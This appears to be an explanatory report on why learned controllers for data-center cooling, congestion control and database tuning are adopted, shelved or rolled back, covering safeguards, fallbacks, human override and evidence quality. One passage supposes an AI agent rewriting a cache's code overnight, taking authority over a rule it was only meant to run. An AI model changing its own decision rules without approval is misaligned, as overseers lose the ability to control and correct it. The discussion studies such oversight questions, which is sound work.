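# Why learned controllers in production infrastructure are adopted, shelved or rolled back

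## What is a learned controller, and what must an operator know before using one?

A learned controller is a computer system that makes or proposes operating decisions using a rule derived from data or trial and error, instead of one written by an engineer. These are routine decisions in running large computing services, such as how much to cool a data center, how fast to send packets over a network, what video quality to send a viewer, and which settings a database should use. Since about 2016, companies have tried learned controllers for each of these jobs, as well as related software for laying out the components of computer chips. Some of the systems took over the job. Others were never used outside the laboratory, and in some cases people reversed what the system had done or took it out of service.

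The operator is the person or team responsible for keeping a production system (the live service that customers use) running. An operator who adopts a learned controller may gain a few percent in cost or speed, but has to explain any outage it causes.

### The control loop

A thermostat is a simple controller. It measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the temperature someone has set, and switches the heater on or off. It then measures the room again and repeats the cycle. Engineers call this feedback, and FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a companion page to a control textbook, gives its basic steps as sensing, computation and actuation. For a large service it helps to add a fourth step, measuring whether the action did any good, because the benefit is harder to notice than the warmth of a room. If the energy bill falls after a new cooling controller is installed, for example, the operator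 still has to work out how much of the fall came from mild weather.

Feedback can also do harm. A plain on-off thermostat overshoots because the radiator keeps giving off heat after the power is cut. If readings arrive late and the rule reacts strongly to them, the system can swing further and further from its target. FBSwiki lists instability and sensor noise among the general drawbacks of feedback. So an operator cannot judge a rule by its individual decisions, because each may be a sensible response to the latest reading while the whole system oscillates.

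### Three ways to make the decision

Controllers differ most in how they choose an action from what they observe. In the keynote *Has Machine Learning for Systems Reached an Inflection Point?*, Google DeepMind researcher Maas (2025) uses "system policy" to mean the description of how a component makes its decisions. A policy in this sense maps what the controller observes to what it does, and a thermostat's policy can be written in one line.

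Most production policies are heuristics, that is, rules an engineer wrote by hand. Kubernetes, the most widely deployed software for running services across many machines, by default decides how many copies of a service to run by comparing one measure of load with a threshold (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration*, 2026). Such rules take little compute and an engineer can read them, but they become outdated. In SIGOPS's *LDOS*, researchers from four American universities criticize Linux for still pacing network traffic by a default it adopted 20 years ago, and say that rules of this kind contain old assumptions about hardware and workloads.

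One kind of learned controller keeps the hand-written rule and gives it a forecast. Maas recommends this pattern, in which a predictor is paired with an algorithm that can tolerate its errors. Google's cloud uses it to place virtual machines. A virtual machine is a rented slice of a physical server, and the server becomes free for other uses only when the last virtual machine on it ends, so it helps to know how long each will last. *LAVA* (Ling, Worah and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicts this from features such as the virtual machine's type and location. The paper also explains why a single prediction is not enough. If the model mistakes a long-lived virtual machine for a short-lived one 1% of the time, and 70 supposedly short-lived ones share a server, the chance that at least one of them will occupy it for months is 1 − 0.99<sup>70</sup>, or slightly more than half.

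The scheduler runs the model again as time passes and uses the new figure when it places the next machine. In one plotted distribution, a new virtual machine has an expected life of 0.2 days, but one that has already run for a day has on average another 4 days to go, and one that has run for a week has 10. In production, the approach raised the share of empty servers by between 2.3 and 9.2 percentage points. The hand-written part of the scheduler still picks out the servers with enough room before any prediction is used, which probably matters as much to an operator, because it means a wrong forecast wastes space but cannot override a hard constraint.

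Reinforcement learning (RL) goes further and lets the learned part make the decision. Developers train a policy by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. In the usual notation the policy π(a | s) gives the probability of taking action a in state s, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected value of

Σ<sub>t</sub> γ<sup>t</sup> r<sub>t</sub>

where r<sub>t</sub> is the reward at step t, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Everything the operator cares about has to get into r<sub>t</sub> somehow. Khilji and colleagues call it a category error to enter a service guarantee, such as a maximum response time, as one term of that reward among several, because training may then break the guarantee to gain on another term. Trial and error also needs somewhere to err. Developers often use a simulator, and the policy then meets conditions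 in live use that the simulator left out, a problem known as distribution shift.

Some real systems do not fit exactly into one type. In the cooling controller that Google DeepMind (2018) described, neural networks forecast how possible actions would affect energy use, and the controller then picks the actions that use the least energy within a set of safety constraints. This makes it closer to the forecasting pattern than to a pure RL policy.

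### How often, how visible, how reversible

The type of learning probably matters less to an operator than how often the controller makes a decision, whether a person can check the decision before it takes effect, and whether anyone can undo it.

In *Defining AI-Native Systems*, Tan (2026) sorts the decisions in a computer system by when each becomes fixed, from the system's first design to the moment it runs. Later decisions arise more often and must be made faster. Runtime choices take nanoseconds to milliseconds, changes to settings take milliseconds to hours, new code takes days, and a new design takes months. The stakes of a single decision are higher the earlier it is fixed. Removing the wrong item from a cache (the small, fast store where a server keeps data it may need again) does almost no harm, while a bad design can make the whole system fail.

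That is true of a single decision, but a faulty policy repeats its mistakes. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (2026) describes a search for scenarios in which a learned controller does far worse than the best of several heuristics under the same conditions. The worst scenarios clustered around a few recurring mistakes. One controller, Park, kept sending small jobs to slow servers while fast servers sat idle. Operators call performance in such rare bad cases tail behavior, and an average can hide it.

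Nobody can approve decisions at that speed. The researchers writing for SIGOPS contrast this with a chatbot, whose users can often recognize and correct a wrong answer. A wrong decision deep inside an operating system may be hard to detect even afterwards. A person has time to review slower decisions, and some of those are also easy to reverse. One example is adding an index, a lookup structure that speeds up some database queries but adds work to every write. The service described in Microsoft's *Automatic tuning in Azure SQL Database and Azure SQL Managed Instance* immediately reverses its changes if it detects that performance has got worse.

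| Decision | How often, or how long | Can a person check first? | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping an item from a cache | Tan: nanoseconds each | No | The server fetches the item again |
| Placing a virtual machine | Maas: 10 to 100 requests a second per cluster | No | Yes, by moving the running machine, at some cost |
| Adjusting data-center cooling | Google DeepMind: every five minutes | Yes, if staff apply each change | Mostly, though temperatures respond with a delay |
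| Creating or dropping an index | Microsoft, in an older release note: about 18 hours for a new recommendation | Yes | Yes, usually within hours |
| Laying out a chip | Once per design | Yes, at length | Freely before manufacture, hardly at all after |

Reversibility alone does not explain whether operators adopt a learned controller. Khilji and colleagues rate routing requests among servers as highly reversible and low in risk, and placing and migrating services as hard to reverse and high in risk, yet production systems use hand-written rules for both. They suggest that heuristics already route requests well enough that a learned component is rarely worth operating.

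Learned systems for chip placement and database tuning need separate treatment because they are optimizers, not continuous controllers. An optimizer searches for a good answer to a stated problem and delivers a result that people can inspect. For a chip, the result is a layout, which engineers can run through independent tools before anyone manufactures it. For a database, it is a list of settings or a proposed index, which an administrator can read.

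Inspection can still miss a poor result. A chip layout program needs a quick score to guide its search, and a common one is half-perimeter wirelength. For each group of pins that a wire must join, the program finds the smallest rectangle that encloses them and adds its width to its height, then sums the results over all groups. Tschand, Wang and colleagues point out in *GenAI for Systems* (2026) that this score omits congestion, signal timing and power integrity, so a layout can score well and still make a poor chip. Someone reading a list of database settings can see that none of them is absurd, but has to run the database to find out whether it got faster.

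### Who decides, and who may change the rule

In advisory mode, a controller recommends actions and a person decides whether to take them. In automatic mode, its decisions take effect without anyone approving each one. The same software can work either way. For example, customers of Microsoft's database service could apply its recommendations themselves or let the service apply them.

A controller is shelved if developers built and tested it but it never got a lasting production role. Reverting undoes one change while leaving the controller in service, and withdrawing takes the controller itself out of service after deployment. None of these terms implies that the controller was good or bad. Frequent reverts may mean only that the checking works, and an operator may withdraw a good controller because its vendor has closed. Shelving leaves the fewest traces because companies seldom announce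 the projects they dropped, so the public record probably makes learned controllers look better than a full one would.

Tan distinguishes executing a decision, called occupancy, from the right to change the decider, called revision authority, and argues that the field routinely confuses the two. Putting a controller in automatic mode determines only who executes decisions. A learned cache policy, for example, picks every item to drop, but it cannot retrain itself or change its own code, and a person installs and maintains it. Tan calls such a component "an expensive resident" because of five drawbacks of running a model live. An AI agent (a system built on a language model that carries out tasks with tools) could be in the reverse position. If it rewrites the cache's code overnight, it has authority over the rule that picks which items to drop, even though it drops none of them itself.

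Tan grades systems by how much an AI is allowed to change: settings, the code behind a fixed interface, or the design of the system itself, which Tan regards as aspirational. When the AI can rewrite code, Tan requires that every change pass a verification procedure and that a verified non-AI fallback stay in place. At worst, the system then performs as the fallback would, provided that the switch back is quick and the new code has not already corrupted stored data. Both conditions matter a lot in a database.

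Tan concedes that the grades depend partly on where values are stored. The same threshold counts as a setting in a configuration file but as code if it is compiled into the program. The distinction is still clear enough for operators to use. An operator who has agreed to let a controller make decisions has not yet agreed to let it, or any other AI, change how it makes them.

### What counts as evidence

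Assurance evidence is anything that helps show that a system will work acceptably and fail tolerably. Operators meet seven main kinds of it.

- Simulation: a team replays last month's requests through the old scheduler and the new one.
- Live randomized test, or A/B test: a random half of real traffic goes to the new controller, and the team compares the halves.
- Operating limits with a fallback: a cooling controller may choose only temperatures within a range that engineers set, and the older rule takes over if the controller misbehaves.
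- Checking after each change: a tuner adds an index, times the queries, and removes the index if they slow down.
- Readable policy: the controller is a short program or a decision tree, and an engineer reads it before release.
- Formal proof: a theorem prover establishes that the rule stays below a stated limit for every valid input.
- Track record: the same controller has run for a year at another site without an incident.

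Teams usually combine several safeguards. For the virtual-machine model at Google, Maas lists backtesting on past data, gradual roll-out, monitoring for regressions, and pilots with A/B tests. The model consists of decision trees, so engineers can see which inputs drive its predictions.

Simulation results are the easiest evidence to produce, but they depend heavily on what the learned controller is compared with. Khilji and colleagues retested a published RL system that decides how many copies of a service to run, feeding it measurements that were ten seconds old. Its cost was 965 units lower than that of the simple threshold rule that came with the simulator. The team then replaced the threshold rule, changing nothing else, with one that works like the standard Kubernetes rule, which ignores small deviations and waits before removing capacity. The learned system's advantage shrank to 23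 units, and with fresh measurements the Kubernetes-like rule had the lower cost. The team had also predicted, for nine combinations of system and disturbance, that the learned policy would suffer more than its rival. Seven of those predictions failed, often with the rival collapsing first, so the study does not show that learned controllers are fragile.

Operating limits and fallbacks require less of the learned component. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) starts with a controller that reaches its goal reliably but wastefully, such as a stable but energy-hungry controller for a robot arm. At each step, a small piece of logic runs either the learned policy or the older controller, in a way that preserves the older controller's guarantee of reaching the goal. In *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies*, Saxena, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose a looser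 approach for operating systems. Engineers specify a property to monitor, such as that no task ready to run should wait more than 100 milliseconds, and an action to take when the system violates it, such as switching to a known safe rule. Such a monitor reacts after the violation, which is acceptable for a delayed task but much less so for an irreversible action.

A proof about a controller covers only the properties someone thought to specify. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) reports an audit of 174 readable control rules written by a language model. For each safety property, a theorem prover either proved that the rule satisfied it for all valid inputs, found a counterexample, or left the question to testing. The best rule never overshot its target and passed every safety check, but it stalled on unfamiliar targets because of a quirk of computer arithmetic that no listed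 property covered. Saxena and colleagues add that many proofs need a model of the surrounding system, and that a model of an operating system is hard to build and only approximate. A controller's track record can also become outdated if an update to the surrounding software changes the conditions it ran under.

Hand-written rules would fail some of these tests too. Saxena and colleagues observe that a program on today's operating systems may wait hundreds of milliseconds for a page of memory, and that engineers still hold learned policies to a stricter standard. Tschand and colleagues conclude from more than 275 papers that "adoption follows verification infrastructure, not raw model capability". That may well be right, but a survey of papers can't easily establish it. Showing that verification persuaded operators would require their own accounts, as well as information about what the system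 cost, who owned it, and what else was happening at the company when they decided.

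## How did data-center cooling move from advice to automatic control?

At Google, a learned system first advised the cooling plant's operators, and by 2018 it was controlling the plant directly. Air carries heat away from the servers, water carries it out of the server rooms, and pumps, chillers (large refrigeration machines) and cooling towers move it outdoors. Running the towers harder uses more power but sends colder water to the chillers, which then use less. The best balance shifts with the weather and the servers' workload, so fixed rules only approximate it.

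### From recommendations to direct control

Google began applying machine learning to its data-center cooling in 2014, and researchers from DeepMind, its AI laboratory, joined the work in 2016. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes how the team trained neural networks on records from thousands of sensors to predict power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a building's total energy use to the energy its computers use. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system could check its recommendations against the building's operating limits. Operators vetted each recommendation and carried it out themselves.

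In a live test, the system cut cooling energy by 40%. Cooling is only part of a data center's energy use, and Evans and Gao equate the saving with a 15% cut in PUE overhead, the energy the building uses beyond its computers. *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), from the data-center advisory firm Uptime Institute, puts the industry's average PUE at 1.52. At a site with that PUE, a 15% cut in overhead would lower it to about 1.44 and save roughly 5% of total energy.

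The operators liked some of what they learned from the advice, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines. But *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that they also complained that the recommendations took too much effort and supervision to carry out, and asked whether they could get the same savings without the manual work.

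This account of what the operators wanted comes from the developers, who name no one who complained. It is still plausible, because the complaint was about labor and came from people who had already seen what the system tended to propose. Google also owned the laboratory and the buildings, so it did not have to negotiate with a supplier over who would keep the savings or pay for an outage.

### The five-minute loop and its eight safeguards

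Every five minutes, the 2018 system sends a snapshot of the plant's sensor readings to Google's cloud, where the neural networks make forecasts and the software chooses actions. It sends those actions back to the building, where the local control system checks them again before adjusting the equipment.

Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms around this loop. They explain uncertainty estimation, verification, the backup rules and the human override, but describe the others in only a line each. Some of the failures in the right-hand column of the table below are therefore inferences.

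| Mechanism | What it does | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | Discards actions in which the model has low confidence | The model guesses about conditions it has rarely seen |
| Two-layer verification | Checks each action against the operators' constraints in the cloud, then against the building's own | A bad instruction slips past one of the checks |
| Constant communication | Keeps the cloud software and the plant in contact | The model acts on old readings, or the plant waits for orders that never come |
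| Continuous monitoring | Watches whether the constraints hold while the AI is in control | An approved action has an effect that nobody predicted |
| Automatic failover | Puts the system in a neutral state after a violation | Staff do not notice the problem in time |
| Smooth transfer | Makes the change of controller gradual | The switch itself jolts the equipment |
| Rules and heuristics as backup | Returns the plant to its conventional automation | The building has no working controller once the AI is off |
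| Human override | Lets operators leave AI control at any time, and puts their commands first | An operator sees a danger that no constraint covers |

Of the eight safeguards, only uncertainty estimation depends on the model's estimate of its own confidence. The other seven can work even when the neural networks are wrong, which is probably why an operator could accept the system without understanding the networks. But they share some weak points. For example, a temperature sensor that reads low can cause errors in the cloud check, the local check and the monitor at the same time.

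Gamble and Gao write that they deliberately kept the system within a narrower operating range than it could have used, giving up some energy savings for reliability, and that they planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

### What the savings figures can and cannot support

Automatic control improved cooling efficiency by 12% at launch and by around 30% nine months later. Efficiency was measured in kilowatts per ton, the power needed to deliver a given amount of cooling. Gamble and Gao attribute the rise to more training data, which grew over the same period from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million.

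Those percentages compare the plant with its own past performance. Nobody assigned days or buildings at random to the old and new controllers. Measuring per ton of cooling corrects for busier servers but not for weather, and Gamble and Gao describe no adjustment for it. Their plot runs from September 2017 to July 2018, so the running figure took in winter data while it was improving. Dan Fuenffinger, one of Google's operators, praised the system for using winter conditions to make colder water than usual. Part of the rise from 12% to 30% may therefore be seasonal, and repairs or software fixes could also have contributed.

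The two headline figures are not directly comparable, so the ten-point gap between them does not show that automation reduced Google's savings. Evans and Gao measured cooling energy at one live site and illustrated the effect with a "typical day" on which the team switched the recommendations on and then off. They describe the result both as "up to" 40% and as a consistent 40%. The 2018 figure covers several data centers over months, uses a different measure and a historical baseline, and comes from a system working within tighter limits.

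### A stricter test in two commercial buildings

DeepMind and Google later worked with Trane, which makes building-management systems, to try a related controller outside Google. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports trials on a university's chiller plant and on a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The controller, called BCOOLER, chose settings for chillers, cooling towers and pumps every five minutes, subject to 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on the resulting sensor readings.

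An action constraint is easy to enforce, because the software simply never proposes a setting outside the permitted range. A constraint on a future reading is harder, because the software has to predict the reading. BCOOLER used ten neural networks that had learned from the same data but started from different random values. Where they disagreed, it treated the prediction as uncertain. From up to 100,000 candidate actions, it kept an action a only if

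μ<sub>c</sub>(a) + α σ<sub>c</sub>(a) ≤ u

where μ<sub>c</sub> is the networks' average prediction for the constrained reading, σ<sub>c</sub> is the spread of their predictions, u is the limit, and α sets how cautious to be (it was 1 in the trials). Suppose that the water must not exceed 45°F and the average prediction is 44.5°F. With a spread of 0.3 the action passes, since the sum is 44.8. With a spread of 0.8 the sum is 45.3 and the software discards the action.

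Among the remaining actions, BCOOLER usually took the one with the lowest predicted energy use, again with a penalty added for uncertainty. In 5% of decisions, it instead favored promising actions with uncertain predictions, in order to learn from the results. The plant's hand-written rules took over if no action survived the filter or if BCOOLER broke a constraint by more than a set tolerance. Either Trane or the developers could switch BCOOLER off, but only Trane's side could switch it back on, by hand.

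The team alternated BCOOLER and Trane's rules daily for about three months at each site. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller ran on every day of the week over a fortnight. The team excluded the first two hours after each changeover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and building load. BCOOLER used 9% less energy than Trane's rules at one site and 13% less at the other. The schedule was not randomized, but it left little room to choose favorable days, and Trane had tuned its rules before the trial, which made them harder to beat. These results are much better evidence than the 2018 figures, even though the savings are smaller.

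The trials did not cover a full year, however, and BCOOLER saved more in cool weather and at low load. Its savings also grew during the trial. Luo and colleagues suggest this could be due to more data, software fixes, and autumn weather that left more room to optimize. The same three factors could explain why Google's savings rose from 12% to 30%, though Gamble and Gao mentioned only more data.

BCOOLER kept sensor readings within their limits most of the time, about as often as Trane's rules did. Some of the limits were so tight that both controllers broke them. Facility managers could easily tell whether a given situation was acceptable, but had never had to write down every condition in advance. Some of their constraints contradicted each other and left BCOOLER with no permitted action. Others forbade things that the old rules were doing. The developers and Trane spent a lot of time finding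 and relaxing these constraints, and Luo and colleagues conclude that no off-the-shelf algorithm would have worked. This work is easier to justify for a company with dozens of similar buildings than for the owner of one.

### Was Google's system reinforcement learning?

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, accepts the Trane trials as a real use of RL but does not apply that label to Google's data centers until a public primary source shows that an RL controller ran there. The alternative label is predictive control, the engineers' term for choosing among forecasts. Google researchers Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018) give some support to this doubt in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, where they describe DeepMind's contribution as a predictive model of PUE that guided changes to water-temperature settings.

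However, Luo and colleagues call their core RL algorithm "similar to" the one used to cool Google's data centers. Most of them worked at DeepMind or Google, which makes their account a primary source of a kind, though "similar" allows for differences between the two. Rawat is also not quite consistent, describing the Trane work elsewhere in the same discussion as building on earlier reinforcement learning at Google.

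BCOOLER works much like Gamble and Gao's system, in that it predicts the energy use that would follow each action and then searches for the lowest figure. It counts as RL because it retrained every day on the results of its own choices and sometimes tried uncertain actions on purpose. Gamble and Gao report that their system improved with data, but do not mention deliberate experiments. Whether a controller experiments matters more to an operator than whether it is called RL, because the experiments take place in a working building.

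### Where can a cooling controller practice?

Developers want experiments because they can learn little from the old controller's logs. A hand-written rule does the same thing whenever conditions are the same, so its logs do not show what a different action would have done. BCOOLER's early models ignored the actions and predicted energy use from weather and load alone. Their average errors looked fine, but the team found the fault by testing the models against known facts about the plant, such as that two chillers use more energy than one at a load of 200 tons but less at 800. The team then trained BCOOLER only on data from its own periods of control, although they had about ten times as much data from the old rules.

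Lazic and colleagues measured the same effect on a Google server floor, where they controlled fans and water valves. They trained one model on three hours of data, during which the software made small, random changes to the controls within a safe range. They trained another on a week of ordinary logs, 56 times as much data. Under comparable conditions, the combined cost of fan power and water was about 7% higher with the second model.

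Meta (2022) called experiments on a live data center risky because a single miscalculation could lead to a loss of power, so it built a simulator. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes the resulting controller. The simulator calculates heat and energy use from the building's geometry, materials and equipment. The RL policy starts from historical conditions, tries different actions in simulation, and learns from those that score best. It can also practice for weather that has not occurred at the site.

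This policy sets only how much air Meta's supply fans deliver, while the existing system continues to control temperature and humidity within fixed bounds. In 2021 Meta put the policy in direct control of airflow at one pilot region. Over the next couple of years, it cut the supply fans' energy use by 20% on average and water use by 4%. Meta reports that temperatures never left the specified range. The 20% figure covers only fan energy, so it cannot be compared with Google's figures for cooling as a whole.

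By 2024 Meta was extending the controller to its other existing data centers. *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026), a visitor's article on Meta's own news site, reports that the company has since scaled the approach to its air-cooled data centers and no longer treats it as an experiment. This is good evidence of lasting use, but the article repeats the savings from the pilot and gives no figure for the whole fleet. It also says that most of Meta's newest AI data centers cool their servers with liquid, so the buildings where the controller has been shown to work are becoming the older part of the fleet.

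Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, a Chinese team, rejected simulators in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), arguing that accurate ones are too hard to build and that policies trained in them rarely work in real data centers. Meta's controller is a counterexample, at least for a company that knows its own buildings well. Zhan and colleagues instead used offline reinforcement learning, which learns from existing records without experimenting. To get more out of limited data, they gave their model a map of which cooling units affect which sensors and made it respect the time-reversal symmetry of physical laws. They also kept the policy close to actions in the records.

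The team tested the software during 2024 in two server rooms of a large commercial data center. The operator at first let it control only 4 of the 11 cooling units in a room. After that worked, the team expanded its control to 6 units and then to all 11. They observed no temperature violations in more than 2,000 hours of operation. This route to automatic control differed from Google's because the software acted directly from the start of these trials, while the operator limited how much equipment a mistake could affect.

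Zhan and colleagues report savings of 14 to 21%, but their comparison is weaker than the one in the Trane trials because they picked periods with similar server loads instead of alternating the controllers. The highest figures, 20 and 21%, come from comparing runs of the new policy in October and November with two days of the old controller in May. In a fairer test, they ran the new policy for 14 days in June and the old controller for the next 14, and the new policy was more efficient at every level of load.

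The measure also favors the new policy somewhat. It includes the energy used by the cooling units in the room but not by the chillers that supply their water, and the policy saved fan energy partly by drawing slightly more cold water. Zhan and colleagues expect the extra chiller energy to be marginal. Fan power rises with the cube of fan speed, so slowing the fans by 7% saves about 20% of their power, which may also help explain Meta's result.

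Even with these additions, the public evidence is limited, given how much the technology has been researched. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that evidence from deployment has not kept pace with the sophistication of the algorithms.

### What other operators would allow

Google and Meta are unusual operators. Uptime Institute has asked a wider group about trust in AI every year, but it changed the question, so answers from before and after the change cannot be compared.

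Until 2024, survey respondents answered yes or no to whether they would trust AI "to make operational decisions in a data center" if it had adequate training on historic data. FOSS Force (2024), a technology news site, reports that 76% said yes in 2022, 64% in 2023 and 58% in 2024. Uptime's chief technology officer, Chris Brown, said trust declined because operators had learned that AI was not yet ready, but he was talking about generative AI, the kind behind chatbots.

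The newer question asks for which tasks, if any, respondents "would allow AI to make operational decisions", again assuming adequate training on historical data. They can choose as many tasks as they like. Donnellan and colleagues give these results:

| Task | 2025 (630 respondents) | 2026 (613 respondents) |
|---|---|---|
| Analyzing sensor data and alarms | 73% | 71% |
| Predictive maintenance | 70% | 65% |
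| Writing operating procedures | 55% | 55% |
| Controlling equipment, such as system setpoints | 35% | 31% |
| Staffing and shifts | 21% | 24% |
| Configuration changes | 14% | 16% |
| None | 6% | 9% |

Cooling control belongs in the fourth row. The fall from 35 to 31% in that row could be chance, but the gap between it and the first two rows is too large to be chance. Most respondents would let AI alert them to a failing pump, while about a third would let it set the pump's speed.

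The survey question doesn't specify a type of AI, and Donnellan and colleagues suspect that many answers reflect reports about consumer chatbots. Respondents who had a chatbot in mind would have good reason to reject AI control of chillers. The equipment-control option also doesn't mention a fallback or an override, so the survey can't show how many operators would accept a controller with safeguards like Google's.

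In *Lack of trust will hinder adoption of AI-based controls*, Uptime analyst Smolaks (2025) lists operators' usual objections, including loss of control, not being able to see how decisions are made, and a lack of accountability for the outcome. Smolaks regards cooling control as proven to improve efficiency but still finds little support for it. Firms such as Vigilent, Phaidra and Etalytics sell cooling-control products. Vigilent has applied machine learning to cooling since 2008 and says this has never caused an outage, because its fail-safes switch to full cooling if the AI has a problem.

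Operators may also be cautious for financial reasons. In the 2026 survey, 71% of the 77 respondents who estimated the cost of their most damaging recent outage put it at $100,000 or more. Operators have to weigh a saving of a few percent on the energy bill against the risk of such a loss. A company with many sites can spread the cost of adapting and testing a controller across them. Operators also have few examples to learn from. Donnellan and colleagues report that the organizations with experience of specialized AI are reluctant to publish their results because they fear helping competitors.

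Smolaks expects operators to prefer advisory tools in the short term because advice builds confidence in the software, even though it cannot save as much as automatic control. Google had an advisory system in 2016, but its operators asked for automatic control once they had to carry out the advice themselves.

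## Where has learned congestion control been deployed, and why not more widely?

At least one learned congestion controller has handled customers' traffic for years. Compira Labs, a small Israeli company, built the controller, which ran on servers that deliver video and games. Meta and NVIDIA also built learned controllers, but their published tests used emulated networks or benchmark traffic.

Congestion control sets how fast a computer sends data over a shared network. A sender that transmits too fast also slows down other people's traffic, whereas a bad cooling decision affects a building that the operator owns or manages.

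### How senders share a link

A sender cannot directly measure how much of a network's capacity is free, so it infers this from the acknowledgments the receiver returns. When packets reach a link faster than the link can carry them, the router in front of it stores the excess in a buffer. This delay lengthens the round-trip time (RTT) between sending a packet and receiving its acknowledgment. Once the buffer is full, the router drops packets and the sender has to resend them.

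Hand-written controllers differ in which of these signs they use. TCP Cubic, the default in Linux, raises its rate until packets go missing and then cuts back. Google's BBR estimates the link's capacity and the RTT when the link is empty, and tries to fill the link without filling the buffer.

Suppose two downloads share a link of 100 megabits per second (Mbps). A fair split would give each 50 Mbps. If one sender ignores lost packets and keeps transmitting at 95 Mbps, the other, running Cubic, keeps losing packets and slowing down. The person waiting for the second download sees only a slow connection. The first sender's operator can therefore measure a real improvement for its own users, even though it comes from slowing down other people's connections.

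### Meta's mvfst-rl

Meta AI (2019) announced mvfst-rl, software for training reinforcement learning (RL) policies to control congestion in its version of QUIC, an internet transport protocol. The company wrote that hand-written rules had dominated congestion control for decades and that, of the RL-based systems, "to our knowledge none has been transferred to a real-world production system".

Reinforcement learning software written for games usually pauses the game while the policy computes a move, but a network sender that pauses wastes capacity. In the paper *MVFST-RL*, the sender therefore keeps transmitting while the policy runs separately, and each decision takes effect when it is ready. This makes training more realistic, although the policy has to act on slightly old information.

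The researchers evaluated their method on emulated networks. Meta AI hoped to try the trained policies in production, but does not appear to have published any such trial. According to the code page for Facebook Research's *mvfst-rl*, the owner archived the code on October 31, 2023, making it read-only. Work may have continued privately, but judging by the public record, Meta shelved the project without giving a reason.

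### Compira's two layers

Compira chose a simpler kind of learning for its controller, a modified version of PCC Vivace. Academic researchers published that algorithm in 2018, and one of them, Michael Schapira, co-founded Compira. *Unleashing Automated Congestion Control Customization in the Wild* (Cohen, Gloukhenki and colleagues, 2025) describes six years of operating the controller.

Vivace has no neural network. It scores each sending rate x with a utility function,

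u(x) = α x<sup>δ</sup> − β x L − γ x (dRTT/dt)

and keeps adjusting the rate in whichever direction raises the score. The first term rewards speed. Because δ lies between 0 and 1, each extra megabit adds less than the one before. The second term is a charge for loss, where L is the fraction of packets that go missing. In the third term, dRTT/dt is how quickly the RTT is changing. It is positive while a queue is building up, so this term is a charge for growing delay, though a long queue that has stopped growing costs nothing. The constants α, β and γ set the weight of each term.

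With invented values of α = 1, δ = 0.5 and β = 10, and a steady RTT, a rate of 16 scores 4 and a rate of 25 scores 5 if no packets are lost. If the higher rate causes 1% loss, the penalty is 10 × 25 × 0.01 = 2.5. This lowers the score from 5 to 2.5, which is below the 4 scored at the lower rate, so the sender slows down again.

This part of the system runs on the server that sends the data and reacts within milliseconds. A second part, in the cloud, changes the constants and some other settings every 10 to 20 minutes. It keeps separate settings for each type of service, each group of destination addresses (such as the customers of one mobile network), and different times of day. It makes a small random change to the settings, measures the result, and over many trials moves toward the changes that worked better. To keep the search manageable, it usually tunes only the three or four settings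 that matter most.

The sender has to handle sudden problems using only its own measurements, while the cloud looks for regular patterns. If the cloud fails, the sender keeps using its last settings.

The cloud tuner needs its own definition of a good result. Cohen and colleagues give a simple example for game downloads,

r = c<sub>T</sub> T − c<sub>L</sub> L

where T is average throughput and L is average packet loss. They choose the weights so that 0.1 percentage points of loss cost as much as 1 Mbps gains. A change that adds 2 Mbps and 0.3 points of loss then scores 2 − 3 = −1, and the tuner moves away from it. If the same 2 Mbps came with only 0.1 points of loss, the score would be +1.

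L counts only the sender's own lost packets. This reward doesn't measure the effect on other people's traffic, so something else has to protect that traffic.

### Limits, brakes and a safe configuration

Compira put bounds on the settings that its cloud tuner could choose, based on controlled experiments. For example, the loss penalty β could not fall below a floor. A simplified calculation shows why this matters to strangers. When many senders share a link, no single one affects the loss rate much, and with a steady RTT the formula's best rate is

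x = (αδ / βL)<sup>1/(1−δ)</sup>

With δ = 0.5, a sender with half the loss penalty of its neighbors would settle at four times their rate.

The same calculation suggests a limit to Vivace's fairness guarantee. Its designers proved that competing senders converge to a fair split if they all use the same utility function. Customizing the settings for each service breaks that assumption whenever two services share a link. Cohen and colleagues say that the guarantees cover a range of settings, but report no fairness measurements from their deployments.

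The sending server also had what the paper calls "emergency breaks", which cut its rate sharply if packet loss was very high (more than 10%, for example), delay became excessive, or the server was sending much faster than data was arriving. The original Vivace had no such brakes and could only adjust its rate step by step. Compira's engineers added them, along with faster decisions and filters for noisy measurements, after their first version behaved erratically on real networks. The sender could act early on partial measurements only to slow down.

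The cloud tuner also had a fallback, a safe configuration that had worked acceptably in many environments. It returned to this configuration and resumed tuning from there if rewards stayed below average, or if loss and delay were unusually high. Like the safeguards on Google's cooling system, these rules could work even when the learned settings were bad.

### The live tests

Compira's customers compared its system with their existing controllers in A/B tests. Servers at the same site ran different controllers and received a similar mix of requests.

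| Service | Compared with | Size and length | Result with Compira's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok videos in one Southeast Asian country | BBR | More than 20 servers at 6 sites, 4 weeks | Higher throughput and somewhat lower RTT |
| Television in two Latin American countries | Cubic | One server for each controller in each country, 1 month | Share of viewing time spent rebuffering down 24% and 29% |
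| PlayStation downloads in North America | BBR | One server for each controller, 3 weeks | Median download time down by more than 50% |
| Video on demand in the Middle East | BBR | Six servers for each controller, 1 month | Share of viewing time spent rebuffering down 32%, start time down from 2.6 to 2.2 seconds |

Rebuffering, when a video stops to wait for more data, also depends on the video quality the player requests, but the player was the same in both halves of each test. Stanford's Puffer experiment studied how to choose that quality.

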